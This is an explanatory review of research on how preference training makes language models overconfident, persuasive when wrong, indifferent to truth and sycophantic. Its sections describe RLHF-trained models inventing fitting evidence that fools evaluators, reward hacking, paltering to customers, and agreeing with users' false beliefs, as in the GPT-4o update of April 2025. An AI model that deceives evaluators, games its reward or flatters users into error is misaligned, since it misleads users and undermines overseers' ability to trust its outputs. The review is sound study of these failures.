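| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better in nine of these ten comparisons, but on a third test, which used science questions, it was worse for both Claude models. Asking for several guesses before the probabilities often helped further. With four guesses, ChatGPT's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues compare this to psychological research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

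A lower expected calibration error (ECE) didn't always make the confidence more useful. Llama 2's ECE on trivia roughly halved, but its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, dropping from 0.865 to 0.793 on a measure where higher is better.

Tian and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Leng and colleagues. Leng and colleagues compared one kind of confidence before and after training, while Tian and colleagues compared two kinds in the same finished models. Training could make stated confidence less reliable and still leave it more reliable than the model's probabilities. But few users ask for a probability, and on questions about misconceptions even the stated numbers were badly wrong.

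### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* instead attributes overconfidence to the way developers score models. The paper examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fairly good reply that contains invented facts. On most of the benchmarks, a wrong guess therefore scores no lower than "I don't know".

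The paper proposes choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model with a probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score from answering at different levels of confidence.

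| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that declines when unsure. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* gives an example from the same research. On SimpleQA, a small GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer errors than OpenAI's o4-mini, but o4-mini appeared more accurate even though it was wrong three times in four.

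This explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it is less helpful in explaining why the answer sounds certain. A grader that checks only for the correct year would probably accept "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1969", so the model would gain nothing by dropping the hedge. Trainers' dislike of hedges better explains the wording. Benchmarks also influence training mostly indirectly, when developers choose which version of a model to keep. The influence is direct when the reward is a right-or-wrong check, as in the last stage of Tülu 3's training, where confident errors rose from 621 to 852.

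*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that both benchmarks and reward models reward a plausible guess more than an admission of ignorance. If so, penalising wrong answers in benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because a reward model that scores hedges below plain statements would still train the chatbot to sound sure.

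## Errors that human evaluators fail to notice

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of replies and showed that people find fewer errors in answers that sound confident. Training could also change the substance of a wrong answer, for example by giving it more believable evidence, and people might then accept it even after checking.

### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correctness, approval and reward. An answer is correct if it is right by a reliable standard, such as the verdict of experts with no time limit. It is approved if a person with limited time accepts it. The reward is the score that training raises, usually a reward model's prediction of approval.

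Approval depends on how often the answers are right and on how well people can tell:

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · f

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and people accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The second figure is the false positive rate. Overall approval is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 66% of them, approval rises to 73%. A developer who measures quality by approval will record an improvement of 13 percentage points, although the chatbot is still wrong half the time.

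Errors that evaluators miss are harder to detect than the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied. In their experiments, the reward rose while simulated approval fell, so a developer could discover the problem by asking people to rate the answers. Those ratings don't reveal the problem if approval rises along with the reward.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama 2 7B answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of the dataset's tests, about 34 per problem.

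After SFT, the researchers trained the models with PPO on three different rewards. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a more general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

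New evaluators then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 native English speakers recruited through Upwork had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

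| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

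With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They had apparently also become less willing to accept correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points while their error rate rose by 15.6, so if about half the answers were correct throughout, acceptance of the correct ones must have fallen by about ten points. Part of the high error rate comes from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so evaluators who were unsure about a correct answer were marked wrong.

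The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% and 76% in the two reading setups and 90% in programming), though with only ten programmers the last result just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

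For each setup, the researchers sampled 100 questions that both versions answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then reweighted the judgements to represent all questions, which makes the approval figures less precise. If the versions differed on 40% of all questions, for instance, those 50 would carry 40% of the weight. The false positive rates don't need this correction, but each is based on only about 100 questions. Increases of 18 to 24 points would still be unlikely to occur by chance in a sample of that size.

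### How the wrong answers changed

Before reinforcement learning, the reading-comprehension model often made errors that were easy to notice. It cited evidence unrelated to its answer, or started by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted its conclusion, its argument was consistent, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing.

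Wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (short named pieces that divide a program into steps). They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find because its structure was clearer.

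Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward favoured programs that work on simple inputs, which were mostly what people tried. The two-test rule imitated the evaluators reasonably well, since its results had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. But the rule involved no human rankings, so the programming result is only indirect evidence about training on trainers' preferences.

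As a control, the researchers trained the models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiments. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

The researchers also trained a small detector on the model's internal activity to find the incorrect programs. It did little better than guessing, although the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

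### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading experiments and found that neither reward model received the passage during training. With only a question, two options and an argument, a reward model can't determine whether a quotation from the passage is genuine, but it can still favour arguments that sound good.

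The code cut the passage given to the chatbot to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated the shortened text insufficient to determine the answer for 86–88% of questions. Wen and colleagues don't mention the shortening in their paper. Their table of training data lists no passage among the inputs, even for the stage where the code supplied part of one.

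When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With two options, that gives an accuracy of about 50%. The chatbot could therefore hardly have become more accurate, and the main way left to raise the reward was to argue more convincingly for a guess.

The researchers then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both the chatbot and the reward model the whole passage. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't process such long texts. They also had the chatbot reason before choosing an answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

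The new model and prompts might also have helped, so Chandna and colleagues ran another test that kept those changes but withheld the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the passages accounted for most of the gain. They report that reward hacking had nevertheless disappeared, because they define it as the reward rising while accuracy falls. This narrow definition excludes a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat, which would still fit the pattern that Wen and colleagues describe.

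In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately designed the reward models to be flawed, and that they never prompted or directly rewarded the language models to deceive people. They withheld the passage to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and they note that popular training software often shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier research had aids, such as a tool that verified quotations.

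The reply is only partly convincing. Trainers judge many claims without looking them up, and the reward model for a general chatbot usually has no source either. But a developer would normally give a chatbot the document that a question is about, and the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF. The reading experiments are better evidence of what training does when a chatbot can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. Some real questions meet both conditions, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

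The human judgements are still informative. The general reward model had learned from website visitors' votes on other subjects, yet training with it produced false arguments that convinced a separate group of people who could consult the passage. But those people had little time. At 250 words a minute, they could read only about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or expertise would have helped.

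The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problems. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the programming training or any of the human evaluations, and no other team seems to have published a replication with human evaluators.

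### Claims that stop following the facts

Wen and colleagues' reading model usually lacked the information it needed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that had the relevant facts in their prompts. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true.

The chatbot worked as a shop assistant with a list of features for three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a product with a particular feature. In different versions of the test, the researchers listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left this unspecified. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that this product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

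| Entry in the chatbot's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Customer satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of replies receiving the top rating after training, even though the chatbot's claims became less accurate. In this experiment, the chatbot either had the correct information or could have said that the information was missing.

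The customers could not notice the errors because they gave their ratings before finding out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues blame this timing and propose collecting feedback after a simulated outcome instead.

### Measuring indifference to truth

To measure how far a model's claims depend on what it believes, Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) · √(q(1 − q))

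The estimate of the model's belief is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked separately whether a product has the feature. In the formula, μ₁ is the average belief when the model claims that a product has the feature, μ₀ is the average when it claims the opposite, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are positive. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

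Liang and colleagues interpret a correlation near −1 as lying, because the model then claims the reverse of what it believes. But someone who lies to make a sale doesn't usually deny the real features of good products. Suppose a model gives half the products a 90% probability of having a feature and the other half 10%, then says that all of the first half and four fifths of the second have it. The correlation is 0.33 and the index is 0.67, which counts as substantial indifference even if every false claim is a deliberate lie. The index can show that a model's claims are only weakly related to its beliefs, but not whether the model ignores the truth or hides it.

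The index can also be high simply because a model's beliefs barely vary. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987 in a test where each scenario contained a known drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk. A model that correctly believed each drawback existed would have nearly the same belief every time, so its beliefs could hardly correlate with what it disclosed. The published correlations also don't match these scores. The paper gives −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would make the index 0.52. A misplaced decimal point would explain this and the other five mismatches in the same table.

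### Intent, belief or wording

Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading speech. The table shows the reported increases after RLHF, probably in percentage points.

| Category | Meaning | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive wording with no substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
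| Weasel words | Vague terms that avoid a firm claim | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

In one example of paltering, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before RLHF, the chatbot recommended a $302 model with one. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model, said it "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and bagless design, but didn't mention that its filter type was unspecified. Paltering also harmed customers more after RLHF. Its estimated effect on how well a purchase served them went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed.

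The models had apparently been trained in a shopping setting, and the increases were much smaller in other settings. In the tests of other assistant roles, the prompts often told the chatbot to promote something, such as a used car with engine trouble, so some of the empty rhetoric in those tests may come from the chatbot following its instructions.

These categories mostly describe wording. Paltering by definition involves an intention to mislead, which the judge could only infer from the text. "Might" and "could" count as possible weasel words, so the judge may mark an honest expression of doubt as misleading, but removing the hedge may turn the statement into an unverified claim.

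People found the categories hard to apply. Ten participants judged each of 30 replies for each category. Their agreement was little better than chance, ranging from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They read only the conversation, without the chatbot's private information, so they often couldn't have known what a reply left out. The AI judge matched the majority on 70% to 90% of replies, and on all replies where at least 80% of participants agreed with each other. In a second study, participants agreed with the judge about nine times in ten, but they had read its reasoning first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced them.

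The researchers acknowledge that their measure of belief, the probability of a single "yes", may not reflect everything the model has learned about a product. Post-training can also change these probabilities, as it did in Huang and colleagues' comparisons, so a shift in the index might partly come from changes in the belief estimates.

The counts of false claims about products are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a theory of intent or belief. They are based on comparing a chatbot's claims with the table in its prompt, although an AI judge had to classify each claim. However, the counts come from two small models trained for customer satisfaction in an artificial shop, and there seems to be no independent replication.

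## Agreement and warmth: when a friendly style produces errors

People may accept a false answer because it is argued convincingly or because it matches what they already think. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes that people first landed on the Moon in 1968 and asks what the astronauts did there. A chatbot may describe the moonwalk without correcting the date, even if it gives the right year when asked directly. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so tests of sycophancy often compare a chatbot's answers with and without the user's opinion.

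### Five assistants and a user with an opinion

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four such tests on Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, whose developers had all used human feedback. In one, they asked the models to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments became more positive or more negative to match the user's opinion. Claude 2 praised an argument about why the sun looks white from space as strong and scientific when the user liked it, but said the same argument rested on a flawed premise when the user disliked it.

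The assistants also often backed down when a user doubted a factual answer and asked if they were sure. GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%, and changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question, which reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The last test used 15 famous poems whose authors each assistant could name. When the user credited a poem to someone else, the assistants often analysed it under the wrong name without correcting the user.

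To find out whether human feedback contributed to this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues turned to the comparisons that developers train on.

### What predicted people's choices

They used HH-RLHF, a public collection in which Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

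P(people prefer A to B) = σ(Σ αₖφₖ)

Here φₖ is 1 if reply A has more of feature k, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight αₖ is the feature's effect, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same collection.

All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a reply. Even an effect this small could matter, because by the two-reply formula with β = 0.1, if people prefer one reply 56% of the time, a model trained to the optimum would give that reply 92% of the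 time.

But a preference for agreement is harmless if the user is usually right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how much each reply agreed with it. The table compares the preferred and rejected replies in HH-RLHF and two other collections.

| Collection | Who chose | Agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
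|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

If each tie counts as half a win, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply about 55% of the time, which is close to Sharma and colleagues' estimate. Much of that preference was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the preferred replies agreed with the user more often than the rejected ones by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. The gap on those invalid claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged replies to their own messages. In Community Alignment, the preferred replies agreed with such claims slightly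 less often than the rejected ones.

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also favoured agreement on contested moral questions, by 14.7 points, so their preference wasn't limited to cases where the user was right. A reward model could learn to favour agreement from cases where the user is right and then apply it where the user is wrong. If most users' claims are valid, "agree with the user" is a simple pattern that predicts people's choices fairly well, much as "write a longer answer" did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the collections. Their grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples, which is good, but its errors could still matter when most gaps are this small.

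### A convincing agreement against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a false but agreeable reply could score higher than a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, they prepared a reply that agreed persuasively, a brief correction, and a longer correction that explained why the user was wrong. They scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI model's judgements of harmlessness.

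The agreeable reply scored higher than the brief correction 95% of the time, perhaps partly because the brief correction gave no details and reward models tend to score detailed replies higher. The longer correction usually beat the agreeable reply, but the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one agreeing with a user's misconception and a longer one correcting it. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They didn't necessarily share the misconception, and the researchers had barred them from looking anything up. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that people can't always recognise a false argument than that they like hearing their own views repeated. A trainer who shares the user's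 misconception might choose the wrong reply more often.

These figures compare corrections with unusually persuasive agreeable replies, so they don't describe ordinary training data. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeable replies to each message and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

### What optimisation did

A reward model that sometimes scores agreement above truth might still reduce sycophancy overall if it penalises agreement more often than it rewards it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each message with a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of these. As the sets grew, the chosen reply became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem.

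The researchers compared this with the same reward model when its input also included an exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. That version consistently chose less sycophantic replies, so the ordinary one had passed over some better options. In a harder test, they instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic and chose among 4,096 of its replies. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's reward model picked one about 75% of the time.

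During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways. It more often matched its feedback to the user's taste, and it more often repeated the user's misattributions of poems. Selecting the best reply had reduced these repeated misattributions, so the effect depends on the method and the prompts as well as on the reward model. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed to it.

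### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The reward used to train the update favoured agreement too strongly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

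In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Unlike paid trainers, users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies in their own conversations, often about their own plans or opinions, and have no written guidelines to follow. OpenAI did not say what its primary reward signal consisted of, so it is unclear whether trainers' judgements had helped to restrain the model. The episode is evidence about users' ratings and how OpenAI combined them with other rewards, but it reveals little about what trainers reward.

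OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

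OpenAI also said that a chatbot's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect without any further training. They placed a one-paragraph description of the user before a message containing a questionable claim. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The effect varied widely between models, with an increase of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

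### Five models trained to sound warmer

A model could also become less accurate when its developer trains it to sound kind. People often soften or withhold an unwelcome truth to protect a relationship, so kind wording and inaccurate content may occur together in training text. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to use kind wording also changes how accurate its answers are.

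The researchers defined warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intent, friendliness and trustworthiness. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy and informal language while preserving the meaning and the facts. They compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, then fine-tuned five finished chat models (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on the new text for two epochs.

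The experiment tests the effects of making a model's style warmer. Because no paid trainer wrote or rated the warmer replies, it can't show that trainers' ratings make models warm. The evidence that they do is weak. Cheng and colleagues found that the replies people preferred were, if anything, slightly less humanlike than the ones they rejected.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared each model's open-ended answers before and after fine-tuning, using another AI model to judge whether they were correct.

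| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

In a regression that controlled for differences between tests and models, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test, and the average relative increase was 60%.

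The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference to the gap. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the chatbot, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example from the paper, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

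Warm models already made about seven points more errors than the original models when the user gave no opinion, which accounts for most of the 11-point gap. A false belief increased errors in both groups, but by about four points more in the warm models. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less accurate in general on these tests and, to a smaller extent, more likely to adopt a user's mistake.

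### The abstract's "10 to 30 points"

The abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The average increase of 7.43 points and the increases on each of the four tests are all below that range.

The range most likely describes particular models under particular conditions. In the paper's chart of three models, losses vary with what the user added to the question, reaching roughly 6 points for GPT-4o, somewhat over 10 for Llama 70B and about 25 for Qwen 32B. A model can lose 20 points in one such case even if the average loss is much smaller. But the article doesn't show how the researchers arrived at the range, and GPT-4o seems to fall outside it even in its worst case. The better figures are 7.43 points for the typical effect on a plain question and 11 to 12 points when the user is sad or has a false belief.

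### Length, standard tests and a cold style

Several features of the training other than warmth could have caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were slightly more often wrong. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found a 6.99-point increase in errors, so length explains less than half a point.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning had not damaged their knowledge or reasoning in general. Llama 8B was the exception and lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed most of the problem.

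To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have the same effect, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a version with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

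This is good evidence that the direction of the rewriting mattered, with a few reservations. Cold text is unusually concise, so part of the gap between warm and cold models may be due to directness helping the cold models rather than warmth harming the warm ones. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o to keep training stable, and they didn't train cold versions of the two smallest models.

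Adding the warmth instructions to the system prompt instead of fine-tuning also lowered accuracy in many cases, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. When the question contained a false belief, the loss reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. The warm prompt involved no new training data, so the fine-tuning conversations can't explain those losses.

### The same conversations without a change of tone

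Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim and colleagues left out a necessary comparison with models trained on the original ShareGPT replies. A model that loses accuracy after training on warm versions of those replies might have lost as much from the originals. Most tests use short factual questions, and a model that adapts to long ChatGPT conversations may do worse on them.

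Shi and colleagues built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions: one with the original replies, one rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and one rewritten in a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for personal problems. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and ran 11 tests.

Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama lost 9 points on TruthfulQA with either version. DeepSeek lost 27 points on school mathematics with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones. Excluding the empathy test, the warm models scored higher than the models trained on the original replies in 16 of 30 comparisons and lower in 11. If warmth were the main cause of the losses in this experiment, the warm models should have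 done worse much more consistently.

The researchers then made a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Most of the losses shrank with this task-matched data. DeepSeek's mathematics score stayed at 82% even with warm replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between training and test data caused most of the losses. But the smaller set also meant less training, which alone could have meant the models changed less. The set also contained 900 problems from the training half of the mathematics test, so the models had trained on that format.

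### Why the two controls disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy after training on ShareGPT conversations, while Shi and colleagues' models lost accuracy with the tone unchanged. Model size may explain part of the difference. The cold models had at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues' models all had about 8 billion. Llama 8B was also the only one of Ibrahim and colleagues' models to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, but for one epoch instead of two.

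The text also differed, since GPT-4o had rewritten every cold reply, while the unchanged replies were ChatGPT's own. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitating ChatGPT's replies could lower small models' factual scores. GPT-4o may have improved some replies as it rewrote them, which would help explain why Shi and colleagues' warm models often beat the ones trained on the originals. Neither team reports the most informative control, which would be a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o, tested on the same models as the warm and cold versions.

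The teams also measured accuracy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues judged free-text answers to questions about medicine and misconceptions, and asked the medical questions conversationally. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for both topics. Ibrahim and colleagues had found little damage on standard tests, so multiple choice may miss part of the effect they observed in conversation. To test sycophancy, Shi and colleagues used opinions about philosophy, politics and language research, which often aren't simply true or false, so their results don't test the 11-point figure for false beliefs.

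### Where a cost of warmth remains

Shi and colleagues' own results still show that warmth made models do worse on some tests. The table gives the change from the starting model, in percentage points, on TriviaQA and MASK, two tests whose questions also appear in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. MASK contains the conspiracy-theory prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues call Disinfo, including a request for an article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. Shi and colleagues scored whether a model, when pressed in this way, contradicted what it otherwise stated as true.

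| Test and model | ShareGPT, tone unchanged | ShareGPT, warm | Task-matched, warm | Task-matched, tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | −2 | −6 | 0 | +1 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | −5 | −9 | −3 | +3 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek | −14 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| MASK, Llama | −16 | −8 | −23 | −8 |
| MASK, Qwen | +32 | +34 | −9 | +20 |
| MASK, DeepSeek | −26 | −11 | −13 | −6 |

On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more than the versions trained on unchanged replies. Ibrahim and colleagues found an increase in errors of about the same size on that test. DeepSeek, however, did better when trained on the warm replies. Shi and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, which can lower the scores of chatty replies. With task-matched data, warmth no longer lowered TriviaQA accuracy by much.

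On MASK, training for warmth reduced honesty only when the training data matched the test tasks. All three warm models trained on that data became less honest than the models they started from, and they scored 7 to 29 points below the models whose tone varied by subject. However, the varied version taught a firm tone on examples about sycophancy, so it may have taught models to disagree as well as to sound less warm. There was also no task-matched version with an unchanged tone for comparison. MASK has only 125 prompts, and Qwen's 32-point gain from training on ordinary ChatGPT replies suggests that the score is sensitive to changes unrelated to warmth.

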